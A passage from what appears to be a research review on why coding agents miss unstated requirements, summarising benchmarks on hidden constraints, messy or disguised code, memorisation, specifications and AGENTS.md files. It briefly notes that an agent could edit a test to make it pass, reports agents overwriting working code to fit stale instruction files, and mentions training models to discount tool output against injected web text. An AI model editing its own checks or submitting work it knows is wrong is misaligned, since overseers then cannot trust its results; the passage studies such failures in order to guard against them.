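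Agents miss recoverable rules in other kinds of work too. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that when an agent moved an old system to new software, it carried over rules that the old code spelled out as checks, but missed ones hidden in optional parameters and settings. One missed rule left energy items out of a list when a parameter called `NaoEnergia` was on. Another stopped users from deleting certain codes, some of which the program loaded from a database when it started. The agent could have found both rules in the code, but it would have needed the database to learn exactly which codes the second one protected.

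Other rules can be found only in discussions. According to *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (2026), a single review comment often mixes several design concerns, and the reason for a decision may be in a different pull request. Finding such a rule could take far more reading than the change itself.

### Code that passes its tests but breaks the intent

So far, hidden tests have usually revealed the missed requirements. *DevIntent* (Haing, Vidra and Setty, 2026) measured how often a model's code passes the tests the model can see but breaks an unstated constraint. The researchers took 49 small programming problems from a public benchmark and removed some constraints from each description. They gave the model the shortened description and one test, then used hidden tests to check the removed constraints.

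| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that passed the visible test | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Of those, broke a hidden constraint | 54.5% | 63.5% |
| 95% confidence interval | 40.4% to 68.1% | 50.0% to 76.5% |

Haing and colleagues generated five solutions to each problem and averaged the violation rate over the problems. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, either all or none of the solutions that passed the visible test broke a constraint in 45 of 47 problems. For GPT-4.1, the same was true in 42 of 46. (They left out the few problems where no solution passed the visible test.)

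Whether the models meet an unstated constraint seems to depend on whether it matches what programmers normally do. Both models always returned the prime factors of a number in ascending order, as the hidden test required, because the usual method produces them that way. They never sorted the list when asked for its unique elements, although the original problem had called for sorted output. Running an agent several times and comparing the results is therefore a poor way to detect a guess, since the runs may all agree because they follow the same convention.

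The violation rates mean little outside this experiment, because they depend on which constraints the researchers removed. In one problem, the model had to swap upper and lower case in a string, and the hidden constraint, which nobody could have guessed, was to reverse the string if it contained no letters. The models also had no repository to search, so the experiment can't show which missing requirements an agent could have recovered from existing code. The sample was small, both models are now old, and one person judged what counted as the intent of each problem. The models may also have seen the original problems in training, which would have made the hidden constraints easier to guess.

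*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a larger study with real repositories. It re-examined 4,487 runs that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks. For each run, an agent looked for requirements that the code might have broken and wrote new tests for them. A new test counted only if the reference solution passed it and a second agent agreed that the task required the behaviour being tested. By this standard, 34.4% of the passing runs broke a requirement. The share ranged from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified to 53.6% on a small set of very long tasks.

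In one task, the agent had to let programmers assign values to a list in reverse order. Its code worked when the values came from another list, the only case the original tests checked, but failed when a list was assigned to itself. The task description applied to this case but didn't mention it. Yao and colleagues counted broken requirements of every kind, including some that the task stated outright, so 34.4% isn't a rate for unstated requirements. They also tried to exclude requirements that the description left ambiguous, so the figure mostly reflects requirements an agent could have worked out. The figure does suggest that scores based on hidden tests miss many of these errors.

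### Whether stronger models will remove the problem

The prompts in SWE-Bench Pro list the requirements, so the rapid rise in scores mostly shows that models have become better at meeting requirements they are given. It is weak evidence that they have become better at finding unstated requirements, or that missing intent is a temporary problem.

The optimists are probably right about recoverable gaps in the long run, because the information exists and an agent can find it by reading more, following more connections or practising beforehand. In a separate test by Wang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra picked out 92% of the relevant messages in a project's history, though only 23% of the messages it picked were relevant. Once PRAXIS had given it the rules, GPT-5.5 passed the most functions of the three models.

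So far, though, general ability hasn't reliably led models to look for the rules. Without PRAXIS, GPT-5.5 passed fewer functions than DeepSeek-V3.2. In the same study by Wang and colleagues, none of the six configurations produced a fully correct list of updated requirements for any of 312 requests. The standard was strict, because every detail had to match, but some errors were serious. In one case, a client asked for a circuit board's battery connector to go on the other side. In a single response, Claude Opus 5.5 first noted that the board needed eight mounting holes of a certain size, then left the whole mechanical layout out of its updated list.

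As agents get better at coding, mistakes in requirements and planning will also account for a larger share of their failures. If the agents in SWE-RPG had never failed after getting the requirements and plan right, their average resolve rate would have risen from 31.5% to 53.3%, and all the remaining failures would have started with requirements or planning.

Unrecoverable gaps limit even an agent that reads the code perfectly. Suppose 100 companies have identical billing programs and each asks an agent to add a 2% late fee. None of them specifies whether to calculate the fee before or after tax, and nothing in their repositories settles it. The agent sees the same thing in all 100 cases, so it can't tell which companies mean which. If 70 of them mean before tax, an agent that doesn't ask does best by choosing that every time, and it will be wrong for the other 30. In general, if the most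 common reading is right in a share *m* of such cases, no agent can be right more often than *m* without outside information.

A stronger model can still do better than a weaker one here. It may judge more accurately which reading is the most common, and it may know things that aren't in the repository. For example, rules about invoice numbers are usually public, so a model that knew the country's tax law might have suspected that the report needed every number. A private agreement with one customer, however, would be in neither the repository nor the training data.

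The limit doesn't apply when a single change is right under every reading. The invoice agent could have filtered out the cancelled invoices only on the account page and left `list_invoices` unchanged. That would have met the request and kept the tax report correct, even if the agent knew nothing about the tax office. A stronger model is more likely to think of such a change when one exists. None exists for the late fee, because the bill can show only one amount.

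In cases like that, a stronger model would have to notice that information is missing and ask for it. Models have made some progress on this. GPT-5.5 did far better than GPT-5.4 on HiL-Bench's software tasks, which are designed so that a model can't fill the gaps without asking. But it still left almost half of the gaps unresolved, and all its questions went to a simulated user who had the answers.

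## Whether hard-to-read or unfamiliar code causes the failures

Some of these failures could come from messy or unfamiliar code. Researchers can test this by giving the agent a complete request and changing only the code. If agents then failed much more often in such code, missing intent would explain fewer of the failures than the earlier experiments suggest.

### Clean and messy versions of the same program

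Trivedi and Schmitt built six pairs of repositories for this purpose. The repositories in each pair had the same architecture, dependencies and behaviour, but one was much cleaner than the other. They measured cleanliness by counting the problems SonarQube found, such as duplicated logic and tangled functions. Both researchers work for SonarSource, which sells SonarQube.

Three pairs began as clean private projects at SonarSource. The model can't have trained on these projects, which guards against memorisation. An agent degraded a copy of each by folding small functions into larger ones, duplicating logic and adding code that never runs. It reran the tests after every round and kept only changes that passed. In one project, flagged problems rose from 94 to 2,825. The other three pairs began as public projects with many flagged problems, and an agent cleaned up a copy of each without changing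 its behaviour.

Of the 33 tasks, 13 involved a single dense function or class, 14 needed changes in several modules, and six were controls in code that was identical in both versions. The task descriptions spelled out the desired behaviour, as in the task about labelling a job timer, but didn't name any files or functions, so the agent had to find the right code itself. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted each task ten times in each version, making 660 runs in total.

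The table shows how the results in the cleaner version differed from those in the messier one.

| Measure | All 33 tasks | Tasks in one dense region | Tasks across modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests passed | −0.9 points | +0.1 points | −2.6 points |
| Input tokens | −7.1% | +1.8% | −10.7% |
| Different files read | +3.2% | +11.2% | −0.6% |
| Returns to files already edited | −33.8% | −20.2% | −50.8% |

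The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests in the cleaner code and 92.1% in the messier code, so cleaning made essentially no difference to its success. It did reduce the number of tokens the agent used on average. In one public project, the cleanup replaced two functions of several hundred lines each with small named ones. The agent could then search for the exact place to edit, and it used 35% fewer input tokens on a task there. In another project, the cleanup left the central function alone and spread the surrounding work over more functions, and the agent used 8% more input tokens on a task there. Excluding the controls, the agent used fewer tokens in the cleaner version in 16 of 27 tasks, so a team can't count on a reduction for any particular task.

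SonarSource had a commercial reason to hope that clean code would raise the pass rate, so the finding that it didn't is more believable. The token savings are less convincing because Trivedi and Schmitt chose the repositories and wrote the tasks themselves. They also reported results for only one model, and over 90% of tests passed in both versions, which left little room for cleaner code to help. The difference in individual repositories ranged from 6.5 points worse to 5.0 points better, so the study could easily have missed a real effect of a few points.

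A more important gap is that the hidden tests covered only the requested change. Trivedi and Schmitt didn't check whether the agent had broken the projects' existing tests, so their study couldn't show whether agents in messy code more often damage something elsewhere, as the invoice agent did.

*Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) found a similar result for Claude Code in refactoring (restructuring code without changing its behaviour). Medium-sized models broke programs significantly more often when the code scored badly on CodeHealth, a measure of maintainability, but Claude Code showed no significant difference. Messy code may therefore be a bigger obstacle for weaker models.

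### When the code differs in more than tidiness

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, which compared agent-written and human-written code. They deleted the bodies of some functions in benchmark projects and had an agent rewrite them. They kept the versions that passed the existing tests, then had an agent work on the benchmark's original issue, starting from either the human code or the rewritten code. Across four models and four benchmarks, agents did worse when they started from the rewritten code in 12 of 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 points.

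The rewritten code's length and complexity didn't predict which issues the agent would fail. A better predictor was whether the rewrite had changed how a function checks its input or handles errors. For example, the original might raise an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version uses a default. The existing tests didn't cover the difference, so both versions passed. This looks more like lost intent than poor legibility, because the rewrite dropped a rule about errors that the human code followed. But a judge model could trace the failing test to such a change in only about a fifth of the cases it examined, so most of the gap remains unexplained.

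The size of the job also matters. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) analysed 45,769 tasks attempted by an agent running Qwen3-Coder. Tasks were harder when the correct fix consisted of many separate edits and when the repository was large. A statistical model using such features ranked a solved task above an unsolved one about 86% of the time. This is only a correlation, and a fix that touches many places may also run into more unwritten rules. The study measured ambiguous grammar in the requests but not whether the requests left anything out.

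### A familiar codebase in disguise

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) disguises the public projects in SWE-bench Verified to test whether agents depend on recognising them. Its system, SchrodingerRepo, uses four transformations that change how a repository looks but not what it does. The paper tests each transformation separately on three models.

| Transformation | What changes | Drop in resolve rate |
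|---|---|---|
| Rewritten issue | The same bug report in different words | 0 to 2.0 points |
| Renaming | Files, modules, classes and functions get new names | 6.0 to 7.4 points |
| Reordering | Functions and classes appear in a different order within a file | 0.8 to 3.4 points |
| Rewritten code | The code near the fix does the same thing in another way | 1.2 to 2.8 points |

SchrodingerRepo renames each part of a name separately. In Django, for example, the class `QuerySet` represents a database query. SchrodingerRepo can replace `Query` with `Ledger` and `Set` with `Suite`, so the class becomes `LedgerSuite`. It then uses `Ledger` for `Query` throughout the project. The agent sees only the new names, and a translator converts its commands back so that they run on the original project. Names from Python and outside libraries stay the same.

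Applying all four transformations together lowered resolve rates by 6.0 points (DeepSeek-v4-Flash) to 14.4 points (Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite). The 14.4-point drop was measured on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation, so it probably overstates the drop on the full benchmark.

The agents also took more actions when the names were disguised. For the two models that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail, over 80% of the extra actions were for finding and understanding code, not editing or testing it. In one Django task, an agent took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the disguised ones, but produced the same fix.

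Chen and colleagues tested whether the disguise makes any project harder to work in by giving GPT-5.4-mini 110 issues that people had written after the model's release. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. It used 22% more input tokens in the disguised projects, compared with 255% more on SWE-bench Verified. They conclude that the disguise lowers scores by removing familiar cues, not by making the tasks harder.

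That conclusion is plausible, but one model and 110 issues are thin evidence for it. GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on SWE-bench Verified fell by about a quarter, from 46.8% to 35.6%. A proportional drop on the newer issues would mean only four or five fewer solved, which chance could easily hide. The model may also have already known the projects, even though the issues were new. Chen and colleagues noticed that costs rose more in well-known, long-standing repositories.

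The drop after renaming also has two possible causes, because renaming hides a name the model may remember and replaces a helpful name with a misleading one (`LedgerSuite` suggests accounting). If misleading names caused the whole drop, the model should have solved fewer of the newer issues too. Its unchanged result on those issues suggests that memory accounts for a good part of the drop, but the experiment can't show how much.

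### What models remember about public projects

OpenAI found more direct evidence that models have memorised benchmark tasks. It had GPT-5 question three other models over up to 15 turns to see what they could recall. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a bug in Django's username check, including the corrected pattern and the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment word for word from a fix to an astronomy library.

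Memorisation varies a good deal between models. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of 186 tasks in which agents build whole projects from a specification, compared the agents' code with the originals in overlapping stretches of 12 tokens. On 30 tasks, more than half of the stretches in Claude Fable 5's code also appeared in the original project. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 showed similar signs of memorisation, while eight other models had no task with this much overlap.

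A model can also fill in missing intent from memory, as GPT-5.2 did when it recalled Django's `edit_only` parameter. OpenAI found that models that had seen a task in training were more likely to solve it because they knew details that the tests required but the description omitted. Scores on well-known public projects can therefore overstate how well an agent would cope with the same omissions in private code.

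Missing intent may therefore explain some of the failures on SchrodingerRepo's disguised code, because an agent that doesn't recognise Django can't recall what Django's developers decided. To find out, someone would have to identify the tasks whose tests depend on unstated details and measure the drop in performance on those separately.

### What names contribute

In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) asked older models such as GPT-4o to summarise Python classes, first with the original names in the code and then with uninformative ones. With the original names, GPT-4o correctly described one program as a Minesweeper game. Without them, it described the code line by line, reporting that the program updated a grid and increased the numbers in neighbouring cells, but never mentioned a game.

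GPT-4o's score for summarising whole classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, and the other three models lost 11 to 20 points. On solutions to programming contests, three models lost only three to six points and one gained slightly. Contest programs usually use short names like `n` and `s`, and the algorithm makes the program's purpose clear. Business software is more like the Minesweeper game, since two programs can do much the same arithmetic for quite different purposes.

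The models also got worse at predicting a program's output, which renaming can't change. Le and colleagues suspected that familiar names were triggering memorised answers. They changed the inputs of known programs and counted how often a model gave the answer for the old input. On the contest programs, GPT-4o did this 13 times with the original names, five times with names that looked alike, and twice with misleading names.

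The models worked from single prompts and couldn't run the code or look at the rest of a project. A coding agent can do both, so bad names should affect it less. The summaries still suggest that legibility and intent overlap, because a good name can record what code is for. If the invoice program had contained a function called `list_invoices_for_tax_sequence`, the agent might have guessed why cancelled invoices mattered. But a cleanup tool couldn't have worked out that name from the code, so someone who knew the rule would have had to choose it.

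### Misleading names, comments and dead code

Names and comments in old code can be wrong as well as unhelpful. In one test, Le and colleagues gave functions names that implied the wrong behaviour, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers up. This lowered the four models' accuracy at predicting the output of 37 complicated classes by 0.3 to 8.9 points. Names made of look-alike characters lowered accuracy more than misleading names did for two of the models, and less for the other two.

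More recently, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested full coding agents in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*. They took 54 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro and made random changes to the code that preserved its behaviour. Some changes were ordinary restructuring, such as swapping the two branches of a condition. Others added decoys, such as an unused function with a name taken from the bug report, so that an agent searching for that name would also find dead code.

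Each agent attempted every task 20 times in the original code and once in each of 20 altered versions. Two harnesses, four models and two benchmarks gave 16 configurations and 17,280 runs in total. The resolve rate fell in 13 configurations, but the drop was statistically significant in only six. The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, and three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of it. The same model and harness lost only 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified. Costs rose more consistently, by up to 23%.

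The logs show how the alterations misled some agents. In one task, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for a word from the issue and was misled by several unused lines containing it. In another, Kimi K2.5 saw a test fail, attributed the failure to a harmless piece of altered code, and submitted its own incorrect change without trying to fix it. MiniMax M2.5 saw in the change history that the code had recently been altered, and undid the alterations. Each version mixed decoys with ordinary restructuring, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the decoys. Not counting added code, the changes affected only around 7% of the lines, so a thoroughly misleading codebase could do more harm.

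Researchers have studied misleading comments less. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) tested models trained to repair bugs and added comments generated from the buggy code. These comments described what the code did, bug included, instead of what it should have done, and they didn't help the models and sometimes misled them. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026) found that comments improve models' solutions to programming problems because their content is correct, not merely because they are present. Neither study tested agents in large repositories. But the result for buggy code suggests that when a team has a model document an old program, the model may record a mistake as intended behaviour.

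### Old languages

People often expect AI to struggle with COBOL, a business language from around 1960 that still runs many bank and government systems. COBOL code combines most of the problems in this section, because much of it is old, private and written in a style that few current programmers know. There is little evidence on how well agents maintain such systems.

Existing COBOL benchmarks mostly test something easier than work on an old, heavily modified system. *COBOL-Coder* (2026) measured translation between COBOL and Java using small programs based on HumanEval, a set of short exercises originally written for Python. Each exercise is complete in itself, so a poor score would point to unfamiliarity with the language. But a good score would be weak evidence that a model could handle a payroll system that several generations of programmers have modified.

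Realistic test material is hard to make. *Spec2COBOLRot* (2026) had agents write COBOL programs from specifications and then deliberately degrade them. Two experts with decades of experience in old systems recognised some typical patterns but found the programs cleaner than real industrial COBOL. Generated programs also have no history of people making decisions for reasons that are now forgotten, so even a convincing imitation of old code wouldn't reproduce missing intent.

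### Varying legibility and intent together

When the request is complete, capable agents usually cope with untidy code, though they often use more resources. Unfamiliar names reduce their performance more than untidy code does, but part of that drop comes from losing an advantage they had only on public projects. Hard-to-read code alone is therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures in SWE-RPG, where agents often missed requirements that the request left out. But the experiments on untidy code and unfamiliar names didn't deliberately withhold intent, so they can't show how much harm missing intent does, or whether it does more harm in messy code.

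*Code-QA-Bench* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing the combination. The researchers asked four models questions about ten public Python projects. The code alone was enough to answer 528 of the questions, while the answers to another 100 came from the documentation. The models answered with no repository, with the repository stripped of comments and documentation, and with the full repository. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 1.

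| Source of the answer | No repository | Code only | Code and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.500 | 0.857 | 0.864 |
| Documentation | 0.629 | 0.860 | 0.931 |

Documentation made almost no difference when the code contained the answer, and raised the score by 0.071 when it didn't. This contrast partly results from the study's design, because Zhang and colleagues had removed anything that depended on documentation from the first group of answers. The size of the second effect is more informative, and it is modest, perhaps because the models could infer or remember much of what was missing. They scored 0.629 on these questions without seeing the project.

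A model that explains most of a design but misses one restriction can still get a good grade, but a code change that breaks that restriction can ruin a tax report. Zhang and colleagues also varied the written information but left the code's names and structure alone, so they did not vary how easy the code itself was to follow.

A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of two or more factors, could settle the question. Researchers could start with Trivedi and Schmitt's private pairs and add one constraint to each task, with a hidden test to check it. They would run the agent on both versions of the code under three conditions: the request states the constraint, the agent has to find it in the repository, or the agent can learn it only by asking. With 33 tasks and ten attempts at each task in each of the six combinations, this would take 1,980 runs, three times as many as the original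 study. Adding tasks would be better than adding attempts, because repeated attempts at one task often fail in the same way.

In the invoice program, for example, the constraint would be that the tax report keeps cancelled invoices. The researchers could put this constraint in the request, explain it in an old commit message, or give it only to a simulated accountant. They would record whether the report still worked and whether the agent asked about the constraint or stated an assumption. They would also have to check that cleaning the code didn't add or remove clues about the constraint.

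Clean code should help most when the agent can recover the rule, because the agent can follow connections more easily and has more of its budget left for searching. When only the accountant knows the rule, clean code might still help the agent notice that the tax report depends on `list_invoices` and ask about it, but the answer wouldn't be in the code. Suppose agents passed 90% of runs in both versions when the request stated the rule, but 60% in clean code and 40% in messy code when they had to recover it. Messy code would lower the pass rate by 20 points when agents had to recover the rule, but an experiment that always stated the rule would show no effect.

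## Whether writing intent down makes agents more reliable

If agents fail because they don't know a project's unwritten rules, the obvious remedy is to write the rules down. Many teams do this in a context file, usually AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness automatically gives to the model at the start of every session. The invoice company could have reduced its intent debt with one line: "The tax report must include cancelled invoices, because the tax office requires every invoice number in sequence."

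*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) reviews studies of context files and reports that practitioners consider architectural constraints highly important, but that rule files consist mostly of low-level instructions about workflow and formatting. Experiments with existing files therefore test intent mixed with commands and general description.

### A controlled test of context files

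*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with no context file, with a file an agent had generated from the repository, and with the file the project's developers had written. Existing benchmarks had no projects with developers' context files, so the researchers built CTXBench, a set of 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects. The table shows the share of these tasks that each agent resolved.

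| Agent | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

On average, agents scored 2.4 points higher with the developers' files than with no file. If the files made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 21% of the time (p = 0.21). Generated files lowered the average score by 1.8 points (p = 0.37). On SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of the original SWE-bench, they lowered it by about half a point (p = 0.87).

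Gloaguen and colleagues report that developers' files outperformed generated ones by 7%. That figure is relative, and the absolute difference is 4.2 points (62.0 versus 57.8). Of the four comparisons, only this one has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.038). It would miss the threshold of 0.0125 that researchers often use when they make four comparisons at once.

Generated files also raised the average cost of a task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBench, and files written by developers raised it by about 19%. Agents with a context file ran more tests, searched more and opened more files. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to leave out generated files and to write down only what agents can't find elsewhere, such as unusual conventions.

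### Why this result doesn't settle the matter

Each agent attempted each task once, and its success rate has a standard error of about four points, so the study could easily have missed a real gain of a few points. A bigger problem is that the task descriptions left little intent for a context file to supply. Many of the original descriptions were too vague to test, and some were empty, so Gloaguen and colleagues had an agent rewrite them all, using the human fix as a guide, and told it to specify the behaviour of new features precisely. Another agent wrote tests to match. In 25 tasks, the researchers then removed requirements that were too specific, such as the exact wording of an error message.

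To check the effect of the rewriting, they also applied it to SWE-bench Lite. With no context file, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 57.0% to 70.8%, and Qwen3-30B-Coder's from 30.3% to 46.9%. These gains are much larger than any average effect of the context files and suggest that writing intent down in the request helps. Some of the gain may come from hindsight, since the rewriting agent had seen the fix. It had instructions not to reveal the solution, but a real user couldn't have written such a well-informed request. Gloaguen and colleagues didn't test the developers' context files with the original, vague descriptions, where the files would have had the most to add.

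Much of what the files did contain repeated the repositories' other documentation. Eight of the 12 developer-written files had an overview of the codebase, as did nearly all the files that three of the four models generated. Agents with an overview took about as many steps to reach a file that needed changing as agents without one. When the researchers deleted all other documentation from the repositories, though, the generated files raised success by 2.7% on average.

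The agents did follow instructions. When a context file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used uv 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. They would probably have followed a rule about cancelled invoices too, but a benchmark measures the benefit of following a rule only if a test depends on it.

Suppose a context file contains a rule that decides the outcome of one task in 50, or about three in a set of 138. Even if the file turned all three failures into successes, the success rate would rise by only about two percentage points, which is close to the gain that Gloaguen and colleagues couldn't distinguish from chance. A company might still find the file worthwhile if one of the failures it prevented was a faulty tax report.

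### Missing knowledge or missing skill

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested whether the way an agent receives a context file matters. The study scored 288 runs on 17 tasks from three Python projects. Agents worked with no context, with the developers' AGENTS.md in the prompt, or with a wiki they could consult on demand. The wiki also had roughly 10 times as many words as AGENTS.md in one project and 18 times as many in another.

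| Agent | No context | File in the prompt | Wiki on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (15 tasks) | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 (17 tasks) | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

Neither agent's results differed significantly between conditions. But the study was so small that it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect. Khatri estimates that reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks.

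Khatri also examined four tasks in which an agent had failed only a few hidden tests, and concluded that the agents had lacked skill, not knowledge of the repository. That fits two of the tasks well, including one where the agent built a complicated optimisation with a bug in it. The other two are less clear. In a project for the cloud service Firebase, the agent renewed a login token only after a request had failed, but the task called for renewing it in advance. Khatri calls this a choice of design pattern, but it could equally be missing intent, because an agent that can write either version still has to know which one the maintainers want. The project's context file didn't help, though Khatri doesn't report that it contained the answer. He leaves open whether a file would help if it stated a relevant fact the agent couldn't infer.

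One of the files did contain such a fact, a warning that the full test suite of opshin, a compiler, took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the whole suite an average of 3.7 times per run with no context, 2.4 times with the file in its prompt, and 1.7 times with the wiki. With either the file or the wiki, it finished about 24% sooner than with no context. This result comes from five tasks and could be chance, but it fits the idea that context files help most with facts that are hard to discover. It also suggests that context files don't always make agents slower or more expensive.

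Mohammadi and colleagues measured the effect of written rules more directly, by checking which of two practices an agent chose. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), summarising that study in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, report that agents chose the preferred practice in 33% of decisions when the project had no written standard, and in 100% when it had one that agreed with the code. Together, the studies suggest that a written rule can work very well when a task depends on it, but that the typical context file seldom contains the rule that a benchmark task needs.

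### What agents read while they work

A reason written outside the context file helps only if the agent opens the right document. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, examined logs of 557 real coding sessions. Agents read, searched or edited documentation in 57% of them, taking 3,033 such actions in total.

| Document | Share of documentation actions |
|---|---|
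| Instructions for agents, such as AGENTS.md | 35.4% |
| Agents' own plans and working notes | 25.1% |
| Tasks and requirements | 9.9% |
| README files | 6.5% |
| Architecture and design decisions | 4.0% |
| API references | 1.3% |

Agents rarely touched architecture documents and design records, where a careful team would traditionally explain its reasons. They may have had few to read, but Gao and Chen didn't compare these shares with what each repository contained. The share for instruction files is probably too low, because the logs omit files that the harness loads automatically unless the agent also opens them. A language model sorted the ambiguous documents, including the working notes, and nobody checked its labels.

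After a failure, such as a failed test or a tool error, agents also seldom turned to documentation first (5.4% of 2,034 cases). Gao and Chen found no case in which an agent explicitly checked its code against a document, though agents may have done so in reasoning missing from the logs. Agents were less likely to run a test soon after consulting a document than at other times (0.5% compared with 2.2%).

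These findings are observational, so they don't show that reading documents makes agents test less. They do suggest that a team shouldn't rely on an agent to find a design record at the right moment or check its work against that record. PRAXIS avoided this problem by showing the agent a function's rules whenever it opened the function.

### Specifications written before the code

A context file covers rules that apply to many tasks. For a single change, a team can use spec-driven development, in which a developer writes a specification of what the software should do, often with an agent's help, before the agent writes any code. A plan and list of tasks usually follow. This lets the developer correct a wrong assumption before any code depends on it.

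Claudino and colleagues scored the documents of 114 open-source projects, partly against an international standard for software requirements, to find out what a good specification contains. They derived EPIC, a framework of 40 practices in four categories, from the best examples. "Expressive" practices cover clear, checkable requirements, and "Precise" practices cover assumptions, limits and unusual cases. "Interpretable" practices keep documents consistent in their terms and free of contradictions with each other. "Compartmentalized" practices separate what the software must do from how to build it.

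One project in the sample required a network tool to return results within five seconds on networks of up to 500 devices. An agent told only to make the tool fast would have had to guess both numbers. One developer's team always writes "must" instead of "should", because an agent might treat "should" as optional.

The most useful practice for missing intent is probably to mark undecided points with a label such as "needs clarification". The label shows the agent a gap that it would otherwise have filled with a silent guess. Nine of the 15 practitioners whom Claudino and colleagues interviewed strongly agreed with this practice, and a majority endorsed each of the 40 practices.

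The evidence that better specifications lead to better software is weak. Claudino and colleagues found that in projects with the highest-scoring third of specifications, a median of 11.8% of commits were bug fixes, compared with 20.4% in the lowest third. But the highest-scoring projects also had a median of 12.5 contributors, compared with three, so they may have been better run. The researchers counted bug fixes by looking for commit messages that began with words like "fix", so the counts depend on how each team writes its messages. The density of bugs that an automated tool found was almost the same in both groups. Claudino and colleagues treat these figures as a source of hypotheses.

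*Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 21 practitioners and a study of 266 repositories. The practitioners reported that specifications made agents more reliable but required more time for planning and review. They used specifications mainly for new features, so their experience is weaker evidence about old code, where a change can break a rule that nobody thought to specify.

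### From an unwritten convention to an automatic check

*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues, 2026) proposes that teams treat their conventions like code. Someone suggests a rule, colleagues review it, and the repository keeps the rule's history. Where possible, the team adds an automatic check whose error message repeats the rule, so the agent can correct its own work before a person sees it. In one example, a team adds a rule and a check after a senior engineer corrects the same mistake in an agent's error handling three times.

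The invoice company could have gone through the same steps:

1. **Unwritten convention.** Two people know that the tax report needs cancelled invoices. The code includes them, but nothing explains why.
2. **Written rule.** One of the two adds a line to AGENTS.md: "The tax report must include cancelled invoices, because the tax office requires every invoice number in sequence." A colleague confirms it with the accountant.
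3. **Automatic check.** A developer writes a test that creates invoices 1041, 1042 and 1043, cancels 1042 and runs the tax report. The test fails unless all three numbers appear, and its error message repeats the rule and the reason.

If an agent then filtered cancelled invoices out of `list_invoices`, the test would fail even if the agent had overlooked the line in AGENTS.md. The agent would see from the failure message why the report needs cancelled invoices, so it would have less reason to dismiss the test as outdated. It could complete its task by moving the filter to the account page.

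The written reason is still useful once the test exists. Suppose the company later asks for a second export for the tax office. The old test doesn't cover the new export, but an agent that has read the reason can work out that the new export must include cancelled invoices too.

An agent could also edit the test to make it pass. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) distinguishes instructions an agent is asked to follow from mechanisms it can't bypass. The company could make the invoice test such a mechanism by running it from a protected copy or requiring a person to approve any change to it.

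Díaz and colleagues made up their examples to illustrate the method and didn't measure its effect. It is reasonable to expect such a check to catch the exact mistake it describes, as any test would. None of these studies shows how many serious mistakes a team would prevent this way, or how much time it would spend writing rules and checks.

### When the written rule is out of date

A written rule can become wrong when the code or the world changes. Mehtiyev and colleagues cite a study by Treude and Baltes in which 23.0% of 356 repositories had context files that appeared to refer to code that no longer existed. For 24 days, an AGENTS.md file in the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, included an instruction to update a document that had already been deleted.

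Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, tested what agents do when the context file and the code disagree. They built 40 small Python projects in which all the code followed one convention and the context file prescribed another. For example, the code might record messages with a logging library while the file required `print`. Claude Code and Codex each added a feature to every project, for 320 runs in total. In the runs without further guidance, 90.1% of their choices followed the file.

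Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 such runs, but usually followed the file anyway. Codex changed existing code to fit the file in 20 of 80 runs, and 17 of those runs broke tests that had passed before. Xu and Wu attribute the agents' tendency to follow the file over the code to how models rank their inputs. The harness presents the context file as an instruction, while code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority, so that hidden text in a web page can't take control of an agent. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment didn't test it by delivering the same file in a different way.

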